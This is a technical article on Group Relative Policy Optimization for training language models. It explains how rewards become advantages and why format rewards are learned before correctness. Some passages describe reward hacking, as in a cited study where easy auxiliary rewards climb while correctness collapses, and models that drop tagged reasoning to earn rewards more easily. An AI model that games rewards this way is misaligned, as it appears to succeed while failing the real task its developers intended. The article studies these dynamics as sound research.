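# Training collapse in GRPO and the gap between learning format and learning correctness

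## How GRPO turns rewards into updates

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method for training large language models, mostly on tasks with checkable answers such as mathematics, programming and tool use. The model answers each training prompt several times, a program scores the answers, and the update makes the better-scoring answers more likely and the worse-scoring ones less likely. The score often has two parts, one that rewards a correct answer and one that rewards the required format, such as putting the reasoning and the answer inside the right tags. Models usually learn the format well before they improve at the task, which is often harmless. But when developers combine a reward that is hard to earn with one that is easy to earn, correctness sometimes stalls, or even falls while the total score keeps rising. Whether that happens depends a good deal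 on how GRPO calculates updates from rewards.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over all the tokens that could come next. Reinforcement learning treats the model as a policy, a distribution over whole responses, and adjusts it to make responses with high rewards more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual approach for chat models, the reward comes from a second model trained on people's preferences. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces that second model with a rule or a program. Wolfe explains in *GRPO++* that the program may compare the final answer to a maths problem with a known solution, character by character, or run generated code against test cases. The checker has to find the answer before it can judge it, so developers usually have to tell the model how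 to lay the answer out. The model therefore has to get some formatting right to earn the correctness reward, even when there is no separate reward for format.

The reward signal is sparse. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard set-up, in which the verifier returns 1 or 0 only after the response is complete. A response of several thousand tokens therefore gets a single number, which does not show which step of the reasoning went wrong.

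### From rewards to advantages

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) as a variant of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) that needs fewer training resources. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues had presented PPO in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). Both methods compare the reward for a response with an expected reward. PPO estimates the expected reward with a value model, a second network that is typically about as large as the policy and is trained alongside it. GRPO drops the value model and instead uses the average reward of several responses to the same prompt.

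A step begins when the current policy writes *G* responses, or rollouts, to one prompt. DeepSeek used 64 in its first GRPO experiments and 16 for its later reasoning models. The verifier scores each of them, and GRPO turns the scores $r_1, \dots, r_G$ into advantages:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the mean of the group's scores and $\sigma_r$ is their standard deviation.

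Suppose a group has eight responses and only one is correct, so one reward is 1 and the other seven are 0. The mean reward is 0.125. The correct response is 0.875 above the mean and each wrong one is 0.125 below it, so the variance is (0.875² + 7 × 0.125²) / 8 = 0.109 and the standard deviation is 0.331. The correct response therefore has an advantage of 0.875 / 0.331 = +2.65, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.125 / 0.331 = −0.38. These figures use the population standard deviation, which divides by eight. Some papers use the sample version, which divides by seven and gives +2.47 and −0.35. The choice only scales all the advantages in the group by the same factor.

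*Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler formula for rewards that are only right or wrong to show what determines the size of an advantage. With $n^+$ correct and $n^-$ wrong responses, each correct one has the advantage $\sqrt{n^-/n^+}$ and each wrong one $-\sqrt{n^+/n^-}$. Four correct responses out of eight give +1 and −1. Seven out of eight reverse the example above, giving +0.38 for each correct response and −2.65 for the wrong one. The rarer outcome in a group gets the larger advantage in magnitude, regardless of what the responses contain. Wang and colleagues object that this rewards lucky guesses too much. If sixteen rollouts answer a question with four options, blind guessing should produce about four correct ones, yet a single correct rollout in such a group has an advantage of √15, or 3.87, whether it came from reasoning or from a guess.

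Because GRPO subtracts the mean reward, the advantages in a group always sum to zero. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) states this as a theorem. In the example, the one advantage of +2.65 balances the seven of −0.38. Adding the same amount to every reward in the group also raises the mean by that amount, so the advantages don't change. GRPO can therefore learn only from differences between responses to the same prompt.

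### From advantages to a changed model

The policy now changes so as to increase the following objective, here in the token-by-token form of *DeepSeekMath*:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{L_i}\sum_{t} u_{i,t}\Big]$$

The sums run over the responses in the group and over the tokens in each response, and a single token contributes

$$u_{i,t} = \min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}$$

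Here $L_i$ is the length of the *i*-th response in tokens, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of its *t*-th token under the current policy divided by that token's probability under the policy that generated the response.

Before the first update, those two policies are identical and every ratio is 1. The objective then pushes the log-probability of each token up if the advantage is positive and down if it is negative, with a strength proportional to the advantage. Every token in a response shares the same advantage, so if a response opens and closes its tags correctly but gets the algebra wrong, the update cannot reinforce the tags while discouraging the algebra. Separating the two requires comparing many responses in which they vary independently. Because the objective divides by the response length $L_i$, a token in a 1,000-token response gets a tenth of the push it would get in a 100-token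 response.

The clip removes the gain from moving a token's probability too far on one batch of samples. Schulman and colleagues wanted to make several updates from each batch to reduce the amount of sampling, but found that without a limit this often led to destructively large changes. Their suggested ε is 0.2. For a token that had a probability of 0.10 when the policy wrote it, the objective stops growing once the probability rises to 0.12 if the response has a positive advantage, or falls to 0.08 if the advantage is negative. The minimum in the formula makes the limit one-sided. If a token has moved the wrong way, for example by becoming less likely when it came from a good response, the unclipped term applies and the full gradient still pushes it back. On seven simulated robot-control tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with this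 clip and −0.39 with no limit.

The clip's effect in GRPO depends on how many updates the policy makes per round of sampling. In the DeepSeekMath experiments, the policy made one update after each round, so the ratios stayed at 1 and the clip had no effect. For its later reasoning models, DeepSeek generated 8,192 responses at a time and trained on them in 16 portions. The policy had already changed by the second portion, so the ratios could differ from 1 and the clip could take effect. As Wang and colleagues point out, the clip bounds only the ratio and not the size of the advantage, so an advantage of +2.65 enters the first update unreduced.

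The last term, $\beta D_{\text{KL}}$, is an optional charge for moving away from a reference model, normally the one that training started from. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. GRPO estimates it at each token as

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1$$

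where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\pi_\theta$ are the probabilities that the reference model and the current policy give to the token. The estimate is zero when they agree and positive otherwise. PPO, as developers used it for language models, subtracted the charge from the reward. GRPO places it in the objective directly, which keeps it out of the advantages.

In practice, the KL penalty is weak. DeepSeek set its coefficient β to 0.04 in its first GRPO experiments. If the policy has doubled a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.2, the penalty at that setting pulls the log-probability back with a strength of 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02, while an advantage of +2.65 pushes it up with a strength of 2.65. Many developers omit the penalty when they train reasoning models. According to Wolfe, this is because a model learning to reason at length is supposed to end up far from where it began. He and his colleagues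 set β to zero and describe that as standard practice.

### The two rewards of DeepSeek-R1

GRPO became popular through *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which reported that reinforcement learning alone could teach a language model to reason. DeepSeek trained the model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with GRPO directly after general pre-training, without first training it to imitate worked examples. They prompted it to put its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another. An accuracy reward checked math answers against known solutions and code against test cases, while a format reward checked that the reasoning was inside its tags. DeepSeek added the two rewards with equal weight and used the sum as the reward for GRPO.

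If the format and correctness rewards are each worth 1, a correct response in the proper tags scores 2, and a response that is only correct or only properly tagged scores 1. Many later projects copied this pattern of adding an easy reward to a hard one. In its original setting, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps, so giving format equal weight does not necessarily make correctness fall.

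The longer training recipe for the full DeepSeek-R1 model added another auxiliary reward, for keeping the reasoning in a single language. Performance was slightly lower with this reward than without it, but DeepSeek kept it because readers preferred the result. The settings also differed from DeepSeekMath's. The KL coefficient was only 0.001, and the current policy replaced the reference model every 400 steps, so the penalty discouraged recent changes to the policy rather than its total drift from the starting model. In the first reinforcement learning stage, ε was 10. At that value, a token can become eleven times as likely before the clip acts, and there is no effective limit on how much less likely it can become. DeepSeek warned that a lower ε cuts off the gradient for many tokens and that a higher one can make training unstable.

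### Four meanings of "collapse"

Researchers use "collapse" to describe at least four kinds of events in GRPO training, sometimes two of them in the same paper. These events have different causes and need different remedies.

From here on, "training collapse" means only a lasting fall in task performance. A run that stops improving but doesn't get worse has reached a plateau. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) describes collapse in runs that added a correctness reward to an easier one, for brevity, program speed or the sign of the answer. The easier reward climbed towards its maximum and the sum kept rising, while correctness collapsed. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports a "partial training collapse" in a mathematics run with a limit on response length, where the correctness score began to decline after about 400 steps.

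**Silent groups.** When all the responses in a group earn the same total reward, the numerator of every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the policy gradient. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing zero by zero.) He et al. call this "advantage collapse" and report that it is common in mathematical training. It happens when the model fails a hard problem every time, but also when it solves an easy one every time, which is not a malfunction. Silent groups waste computation and can bring learning to a halt, but they cannot by themselves make the policy worse, because zero advantages don't change it. They are easy to miss because the loss and accuracy curves look steady.

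**Different total rewards can produce the same advantages.** Liu and colleagues give an example with two rollouts, each scored on two rewards that are each 0 or 1. If the rollouts' totals are 0 and 1, their advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the advantages are the same, even though the better rollout earned both rewards instead of one. (These values use the sample standard deviation; the population version would give −1 and +1.) The group still produces an update, but the update loses information about what the responses achieved. Liu and colleagues call this "reward collapse". *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) uses the same phrase for a sudden drop in response length and accuracy under a length penalty, which is a training collapse in the sense above.

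**Entropy collapse.** Entropy measures the randomness of the policy's choices. If two next tokens each have a probability of 0.5, the entropy is 0.69; at 0.99 and 0.01, it is 0.06. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) defines entropy collapse as a large fall in entropy during training to a very low level. It lists the clipping threshold, the number of updates per batch of samples and the diversity of the training data as influences. A policy with almost no randomness may write nearly the same response *G* times. The rewards would then be equal, making every advantage zero, so the group would provide no learning signal from its rewards.

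Low entropy is a poor sign of falling performance, because a model that has learned to solve a problem reliably also becomes less random. *Long-MDR* (2026), which studies research agents that take 75 or more turns with their tools, uses the term "premature entropy collapse" only for a sharp drop in entropy while the reward is still below what the run could eventually reach. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) compared six training objectives at two model sizes and found that the entropy curves gave no stable ranking of the models' accuracy. In most of its comparisons, token entropy was higher in failed responses than in successful ones.

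Someone monitoring a run therefore needs to watch several curves. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's guide that draws on runs on one or a few GPUs, sorts failures by what shows up on the dashboard. When reward rises but evaluation scores fall, the guide recommends first inspecting each component of the reward. When reward stays at zero, it recommends first checking the variance within groups, the code that extracts the answer, and the format reward. It lists collapsing entropy separately, with its own remedies.

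The events can also occur together. *CIGPO* (2026) reports a GRPO run on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require evidence from several documents, in which the model lost the required format. By step 200, every response earned the minimum reward of −2. Task performance had collapsed, and the model was writing garbled text with very high entropy, the opposite of entropy collapse. Every group was silent, meaning all its advantages were zero, so the rewards could no longer move the model back to the required format.

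## Why format is usually learned before correctness

GRPO learns only from differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. A model therefore learns to earn a reward faster when its responses often differ in that reward and when those differences consistently favor the same change to the model. A format reward usually meets both conditions. Most models already produce the required format some of the time before training. A handful of tokens decide whether a response earns the reward, and the same tokens are right for every prompt, so the updates from different prompts add up.

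### A higher starting success rate

For a very simple policy, one can work out the effect of the starting rate exactly. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, use a policy with a single parameter θ that gives one of two answers, "yes" or "no". "Yes" earns a reward of 1 and "no" earns 0. The probability of "yes" is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta}}$$

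so training should raise θ. The log-probability of "yes" changes with θ at the rate 1 − p, and that of "no" at the rate −p.

Suppose *k* of the *G* rollouts in a group say "yes". As the previous section showed, each of them then has the advantage $\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$, and each "no" has $-\sqrt{k/(G-k)}$. The GRPO update multiplies each rollout's advantage by the rate of change of its log-probability and averages over the group:

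$$g = \frac{1}{G}\Big[k\sqrt{\tfrac{G-k}{k}}\,(1-p) + (G-k)\sqrt{\tfrac{k}{G-k}}\;p\Big] = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

The right-hand side is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. In a very large group, *k*/*G* is close to *p*, and the step is close to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Some GRPO variants, such as Dr. GRPO, subtract the mean but do not divide by the standard deviation. This makes their step smaller by a factor of the standard deviation, so it scales with p(1 − p).

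We can compare training only on the reward for a format the model gets right 40% of the time with training only on the reward for a kind of problem it solves 2% of the time.

| | p = 0.4 | p = 0.02 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO step, very large group | 0.49 | 0.14 | 3.5 |
| GRPO step, average over groups of 8 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 9 |
| Step without the division, very large group | 0.24 | 0.02 | 12 |
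| Silent groups at G = 8 | 2% | 85% | |

The square-root formula understates the gap at the group sizes that developers use. A group gives no learning signal when its rollouts all succeed or all fail, which happens with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. At a 2% success rate, 85% of groups of eight contain no success, which reduces the average step from 0.14 to 0.05. More rollouts would help, but the hard reward needs many more of them. Bay and Yearick calculate that a prompt with a 50% success rate gets 95% of its large-group step from 11 rollouts, while a prompt with a 5% success rate needs 69.

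These steps are measured in θ, and the gap in the success rate is even wider. A small change in θ changes *p* by p(1 − p) times as much, so it has little effect when *p* is near 0 or 1. With both effects combined, the first update at G = 8 raises the 40% success rate about 110 times as much as the 2% one. Learning on the hard reward speeds up as the model gets better at earning it. Even with very large groups, though, a policy that starts at 2% needs about 17 times as many small steps to reach 50% as one that starts at 40%.

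Dividing by the standard deviation therefore helps the harder reward by narrowing the gap in step size from a factor of 12 to 3.5 in large groups. Bay and Yearick saw the same effect in a simulation with 6,000 prompts, each with its own yes/no policy, where GRPO improved on the hardest prompts and Dr. GRPO stalled.

Unlike this policy, a real language model may succeed more often on some problems than on others. An average success rate of 40% can mean that the model solves every problem two times in five, or that it always solves two-fifths of the problems and never solves the rest. In the second case, every group is silent. Mathematics datasets lie between these extremes. Using recorded solve rates for 215,608 problems in the Big-Math dataset, Bay and Yearick estimated that 44% of groups of eight are silent. Format failures are probably spread more evenly across problems, because the required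 tags do not depend on the question. The calculation also treats each reward separately, whereas GRPO usually adds the two and divides the sum by a single standard deviation.

### Few decisive tokens and one shared pattern

The starting rates differ partly because a correct format requires fewer correct choices than a correct solution. Suppose a response needs an opening tag and a closing tag, and the model writes each correctly with probability 0.63. It gets the format right 40% of the time. A ten-step solution, with each step correct with probability 0.68, is correct only 2% of the time. Training that makes one of the two tags certain raises the format rate from 0.40 to 0.63, while training that makes one of the ten steps certain raises the solution rate from 0.021 to 0.031, a change that is hard to detect in groups of eight responses.

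Credit assignment is also easier for format because only a few tokens decide the reward. GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so a correct solution reinforces its filler, and any slips it recovered from, as strongly as the step that solved the problem. A format reward also reinforces irrelevant tokens, but the decisive ones are the same in every response. Updates to the other tokens vary between rollouts and tend to cancel, while updates to a closing tag keep the same direction. In mathematics, the decisive step is less consistent, since it may be a substitution in one solution and a case distinction in another.

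Updates from different prompts also add up to a larger change when they reinforce the same pattern. In a batch of 128 prompts, updates of equal size that point in the same direction have a sum 128 times as long as a single update. If the directions are unrelated, the sum is only about √128, or 11, times as long. A tag is close to the first case because the model should write the same characters whatever the question. Correctness falls in between, because some habits, such as careful arithmetic, help on many problems, while the answer to one problem doesn't help on the next.

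Some indirect evidence supports this account. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* examined the gradients while a 4-billion-parameter model trained on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems. The gradient contributions of a group's rollouts lay mostly along about two directions, whether the group had two, four or eight rollouts. The paper suggests that GRPO reinforces successful responses as whole units, which would favour learning templates over learning how to combine steps. This is only a conjecture about format learning, because a group of two can have at most two directions and the run had no format reward for comparison. A comparison by Li and colleagues is more relevant, although it concerns brevity, program speed and negative answers instead of tags. Over 300 steps of training on one reward alone, these easy rewards moved the policy 2.8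 to 23 times as far from its starting point as correctness did.

### How much of the early gain is format

*Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (Xin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest measurement by training the same models with two different rewards. The first reward was 1 if the final answer matched the known solution. The second was 1 if the response put its answer in a LaTeX box and the box contained valid mathematics, whether or not the answer was correct. Training with both rewards used GRPO with eight rollouts per prompt and 128 prompts per batch.

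Two versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one trained with a format-only reward and the other with a correctness reward, improved together for about the first 15 steps on three sets of competition and school mathematics problems. This early phase accounted for roughly 85% of the total improvement. The format-only model had barely improved further after 100 steps, while the correctness model kept improving.

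The gap that developed was small for the Qwen models and much larger for some others. The table gives average percent accuracy on the three test sets. The last column is the gain from the format-only reward divided by the gain from the correctness reward.

| Model | Before training | Correctness reward | Format-only reward | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1 | 43.1 | 41.0 | 87% |
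| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6 | 53.0 | 51.6 | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2 | 64.5 | 62.6 | 77% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3 | 13.1 | 13.2 | 101% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (OctoThinker version) | 18.7 | 38.7 | 30.4 | 59% |
| Mistral-7B (Mathstral version) | 23.6 | 32.9 | 27.7 | 44% |

The Qwen results might be suspect, since other researchers have found signs that Qwen2.5 models had already seen some popular test problems. Xin and colleagues therefore also tested the 7B model on three test sets they considered uncontaminated. Accuracy there rose from 5.2% to 16.3% with the correctness reward and to 14.6% with the format-only reward, so the pattern held. Given the Llama and Mistral rows, one still should not assume that format accounts for nearly all of the gain from reinforcement learning in mathematics, because the starting model matters a great deal.

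It may seem odd that a reward that ignores the answer can improve accuracy at all. Part of the explanation lies in how the tests read the answers. A strict parser accepts an answer only if it appears in the required place, and counts everything else as wrong. The accuracy it reports is therefore

$$\text{measured accuracy} = f \times c$$

where *f* is the share of responses in the right format and *c* is the share of those responses that are correct. If a model reasons its way to the right answer 60% of the time but uses the tags in only 40% of its responses, whether or not they are right, a strict parser reports 24%. Once the model has learned the tags, the parser reports 60%, although the model is no better at mathematics.

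This formula gives a rough idea of how much of the gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B was of this kind. On the MATH500 problems, Xin and colleagues measured format and answer accuracy separately, with random sampling:

| Training | Correct format | Correct answer | Correct answers among formatted responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 61.7% | 70.7% |
| Format-only reward | 96.3% | 70.1% | 72.8% |
| Correctness reward | 95.0% | 74.0% | 77.9% |

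The last column is answer accuracy divided by format accuracy, assuming that a badly formatted response never counts as correct. If this ratio had stayed at 70.7% under the format-only reward, better formatting alone would have raised measured accuracy to 68.1%, accounting for 6.4 of the 8.4 points gained. With the correctness reward, better formatting accounts for 5.4 of the 12.3 points gained, and the rest comes from a higher rate of correct answers among formatted responses. So correctness training taught this model something that the format reward could not.

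The calculation is approximate, because the problems on which the untrained model lost the format may have been harder than average. The format gain also included an improvement that a user would notice, beyond any change in how the parser read the responses. At the start of training, the model often repeated itself, for instance by stacking one answer box after another, and this largely disappeared within 15 steps. But the model had probably not learned much new mathematics. When Xin and colleagues allowed 64 attempts at each MATH500 problem, the untrained model and the model trained on format alone each solved 94.0% of the problems at least once, and the model trained on correctness solved 94.4%.

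### Separate and combined rewards in a small model

An experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct shows the difference in speed more directly. Each run used 100 GSM8K training problems, eight rollouts per prompt and one random seed. The prompt asked the model to put its final answer in tags.

In a run that rewarded only the tags, the share of properly tagged responses rose from 0.438 to 0.967 in 20 steps and reached 1.000 by step 60. A second run rewarded only accuracy, using a lenient parser that accepted the correct number anywhere in the response. Accuracy by this measure rose from 0.377 to 0.468 in the first 20 steps and was 0.498 after 100. A third run combined the two rewards, with a weight of 0.7 on accuracy and 0.3 on format. In the first 20 steps, the format rate rose from 0.390 to 0.645, while accuracy, judged by the last number in the response, fell from 0.258 to 0.223. By step 100,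 the format rate was 0.838 and accuracy was 0.325.

The early dip in accuracy could be noise, because the tests were so small and only one seed was used, but the jump in format score to 0.967 is far too large to be noise. In the combined run, the model learned the format first and still became more accurate, so learning in this order does not by itself harm correctness.

Training the half-billion-parameter model on format alone reduced its accuracy from 0.228 to 0.025, whereas the format-only reward of Xin and colleagues improved accuracy. A format-only reward does not penalize worse reasoning, so the effect on reasoning depends on which formatted responses the model happens to drift towards. Qwen2.5-Math apparently drifted towards tidy solutions, and the half-billion-parameter model towards much worse ones.

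The choice of parser also determines whether a correctness reward teaches the format, because a strict parser effectively includes a format reward in the correctness reward. In the run with the lenient parser, the share of tagged responses fell from 0.390 to 0.062, since the model could earn the full reward without tags. By contrast, Xin and colleagues' correctness reward raised format accuracy from 87.3% to 95.0%.

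A strict parser can miss most of a model's correct answers. When a stronger model judged 500 responses from the same small model, it found 140 correct. A parser that looked only inside the tags credited 44 of those, while one that took the last number in the response credited 128. Accuracy measured by the strict parser could therefore triple without any change in the model's arithmetic. Plotting the format rate beside the accuracy curve, or scoring the same responses with a second, more lenient parser, would show this.

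### Tool calling, where correctness came first

Models do not always learn format before correctness. In *ToolRL*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer requests by calling external tools, such as a function that finds films showing in a given city. At each turn, the model has to write its reasoning in one field, then fill in a field for tool calls, a field for its reply to the user, or both. The format reward is 1 if all the required fields appear in the right order and 0 otherwise.

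The correctness reward runs from −3 to 3 and gives partial credit. It compares the model's tool calls with the reference calls and adds up points for matching tool names, parameter names and parameter values. The total, $R_{\max}$, is then rescaled by the highest possible total, $S_{\max}$:

$$R_{\text{correct}} = 6 \cdot \frac{R_{\max}}{S_{\max}} - 3$$

If the reference is a single call with two parameters, a response can earn one point for the tool, one for the set of parameter names and one for each value, for a maximum of 4. A response with the right tool and parameter names but one wrong value gets 3 points, which gives a reward of 1.5. A response with only the right tool gets a reward of −1.5. Qian and colleagues added this reward to the format reward and trained with four rollouts per prompt and no KL penalty. Liu and colleagues later used the same two rewards in their tool-calling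 experiments.

When He, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained on this task with ordinary GRPO in *SAW*, the two rewards rose in the reverse of the usual order. The correctness reward climbed steeply and levelled off by about steps 25 to 30, while the format reward stayed near zero. The format reward began to rise quickly only after correctness had largely stopped improving, and it levelled off much later. This observation is the starting point for their method of changing the reward weights during training. The training reward can level off before the model has mastered tool use. On the fourth version of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test, the smaller of their two models scored 31.25% before training and 32.55% after training with ordinary GRPO.

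The derivation for the yes/no policy suggests one reason for this order. A format reward that starts near zero has no early advantage. If 1% of responses have all the fields in the right order, then 96% of groups of four contain no properly formatted response. The correctness reward does not have this problem, because partial credit gives a call with one wrong value a higher score than a call to the wrong tool, even when no response in the group is fully correct. As defined, it also depends only on the tool calls, so a response that leaves out the reasoning field can earn nothing for format and still score 3 for correctness.

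Another possible reason is that the correctness reward can vary by 6 points and the format reward by only 1. Suppose four responses score 3, 1.5, 1.5 and −1.5 for correctness, and one of the two middle responses also earns the format point. The totals are 3, 2.5, 1.5 and −1.5, so the two middle responses have advantages of +0.64 and +0.07. The format point makes a difference of 0.57, much less than the 2.58 between the best and worst responses. Later in training, all four responses might score 3 for correctness, with one of them in the right format. Its advantage is then +1.73, against −0.58 for the others. The format point now makes a difference of 2.31, four times as much as before, because differences in correctness no longer increase the standard deviation.

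This would explain why the format reward rose sharply just as correctness levelled off. The wide range for correctness was deliberate. Qian and colleagues note that earlier projects also gave correctness more weight so that models would not be rewarded for superficial formatting. The low starting rate and the unequal ranges would both lead to the order that He and colleagues observed, and we cannot tell from the reward curves alone how much each contributed.

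### A reasoning format that models dropped

Some formats are also easier than others. Sanyal, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Optimization Prefers the Path of Least Resistance*, gave models a choice of formats on mathematics, programming and logic tasks. Models earned the same format reward for one tagged reasoning block and one tagged answer block, for several of each in alternation, or for a tagged answer alone. They earned a separate reward for correctness. In every run, the models ended up giving only the answer.

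Dropping the tagged reasoning often made models less accurate. Sanyal and colleagues compared models that could choose whether to reason first with models that earned the format reward only if they did. The models without a choice did better in 21 of 24 combinations of model and task. On GSM8K, for example, Qwen-2.5 7B scored 92.4% when it had to reason first and 85.5% when it had the choice. The tagged reasoning evidently helped with many of these problems, but the extra correct answers did not give a strong enough training signal to preserve it.

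To study the order of learning, Sanyal and colleagues then nested three formats. The easiest required the answer to be in a box. The medium one also required answer tags around the box, and the hardest added a tagged block of reasoning before the answer. A response in the hardest format therefore earned all three rewards. Although the rewards were equal, the models learned the formats from easiest to hardest. The easiest approached its maximum within 200 to 300 steps, and the medium one began its steep rise as the easiest levelled off.

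Even when the hardest format earned four times the reward of the easiest, the models learned the easiest first. The paper's summary says that they still collapsed to simpler formats, but its detailed results describe a delay in learning the harder ones. The models made progress almost only on the easiest format for the first 150 to 200 steps, then learned the medium and hardest formats nearly together.

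The incentive to learn the hardest format was also weaker than its fourfold reward suggests. The rewards for the easiest, medium and hardest formats were 1, 2 and 4, but missing any of them gave a reward of −4. Getting the easiest format right instead of wrong therefore raised the reward by 5 points, and getting the hardest right raised it by 8, only 1.6 times as much. The GRPO runs also used only five rollouts per prompt and the Dr. GRPO loss, which does not divide by the standard deviation. By the calculation for the yes/no policy, both choices slow the learning of rare successes.

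In a third version, a response could satisfy only one of the three formats, and each format earned the same reward. Every run settled on the easiest format, while the rewards for the other two stayed at their starting values. This is the strongest case of a format being dropped altogether, but the harder format did not have a fourfold reward advantage in this version.

The format a model learns may not be the one closest to its initial behavior. In experiments that left the response format open, Sanyal and colleagues compared two strengths of the KL penalty. With β = 0.1, the policy moved far from its starting point and began giving short, answer-only responses. With β = 0.3, it stayed close to its starting point and its reward remained lower. In another run, the responses suddenly became shorter and the reward rose, but only after about 600 steps. Models may therefore need time to find an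 easy pattern, but can adopt it quickly once enough of their responses contain it.

How easy a reward is to earn thus depends on the policy being trained. Qwen2.5-Math-7B put its answers in a valid box 87% of the time before any training, while the models in the tool-calling task almost never produced all the required fields. Both rewards were for format, but only the first was easy at the start. Developers can check this before a run by sampling a few groups of responses from the untrained model and counting, for each reward, how many groups contain both high and low scores. They would need to repeat the check during training. The formula for the yes/no policy gives as small a step for a format that the model gets right 98% of the time as for one that it gets right 2% of the time.

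## What is lost when rewards are added before normalisation

Most projects that train on several rewards add them together before applying GRPO's formula. DeepSeek-R1 did this with accuracy and format rewards. *REC-RL* (2026), which trains a model to count the objects that match a description, also adds accuracy and format rewards, with equal weights. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation for a widely used training library, describes a weighted sum of all the developer's reward functions. GRPO therefore calculates the advantage from one total per response, regardless of which reward the points came from.

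*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) states as a proposition that a response's advantage depends only on the sum of its rewards if the other responses in the group stay the same. Its models write image captions, which are scored separately for precision, coverage and language quality. With equal weights, a caption that scores 0.9 for precision and 0.1 for coverage gets the same advantage as one with those scores reversed and the same language score.

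### One correct answer among eight

Suppose a model answers a problem eight times. One response is correct but lacks the required tags, four have the tags but a wrong answer, and three have neither the tags nor a correct answer. Correctness and format each earn a reward of 1, and the parser can find the correct answer without the tags. The total rewards have a mean of 0.625 and a standard deviation of 0.484.

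| Response | Number | Total reward | Advantage | Advantage with the correctness reward only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, no tags | 1 | 1 | +0.77 | +2.65 |
| Wrong, with tags | 4 | 1 | +0.77 | −0.38 |
| Wrong, no tags | 3 | 0 | −1.29 | −0.38 |

The first five responses each get +0.77, so the four wrong ones with tags receive +3.10 in total, four times the reinforcement of the correct one. With the correctness reward alone, the update would have made those four responses less likely.

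Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, write the GRPO advantage in a form that shows where the +0.77 comes from. With $c_i$ for a response's correctness reward, $f_i$ for its format reward and σ for the standard deviation of the totals, it is

$$A_i = \frac{(c_i - \bar{c}) + (f_i - \bar{f})}{\sigma}$$

where the bars mark group means. For the correct response, correctness contributes 0.875 / 0.484 = +1.81 and the missing tags contribute −0.5 / 0.484 = −1.03. For a wrong response with tags, the contributions are −0.26 and +1.03. The correct response thus loses reinforcement in two ways. The format reward increases the standard deviation, which shrinks the contribution from correctness from 2.65 to 1.81, and the missing tags then cost it another 1.03.

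The update still favors correctness slightly, since the advantages of the seven wrong responses add up to −0.77. But the advantages of the four responses with tags add up to +3.10 and those of the four without tags to −3.10, so the update favors tags four times as strongly as correctness.

Equal weights do not give the two rewards equal influence, because the rewards vary by different amounts within the group. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, derive the correlation between the advantage and each reward $R_k$:

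$$\text{Corr}(R_k, A) = \frac{\sigma_k^2 + X_k}{\sigma\,\sigma_k}$$

Here $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of that reward and $X_k$ is its covariance with the other rewards. The paper proves the formula for very large groups and substitutes the group's own statistics when the group is small. In the example, the covariance between correctness and format is −0.0625, which is negative because the only correct response lacks the tags. The correlation with the advantage is 0.77 for format and 0.29 for correctness. A reward that is either 0 or 1 varies most when half the responses earn it, so format has the most influence when the model is midway through learning it.

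The four-to-one ratio depends on the correct response lacking the tags. If the correct response were one of the four with tags, the totals would be one 2, three 1s and four 0s. The correct response would get +1.98, more than the combined +1.62 for the three wrong responses with tags. But each of those three would get +0.54, so the update would still reinforce wrong answers.

A strict parser makes the original example worse, because the correct response has no tags and so earns nothing for correctness. Four responses then total 1 and four total 0. After normalisation, the wrong responses with tags get an advantage of +1, and the correct response gets −1, the same as the three that failed at both.

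GRPO reinforces any response that scores above its group's average, so it can reinforce wrong answers. Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make this point in *CoRPO* about rewards that give partial credit, and note that it happens often early in training and on difficult tasks, when most responses fail and the average is low. When the average falls below the lowest score that counts as correct, they use that score as the baseline instead. No such threshold would work on a total reward that weights format and correctness equally, because a correct response without tags and a wrong response with tags both score 1.

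### When the format weight has no effect

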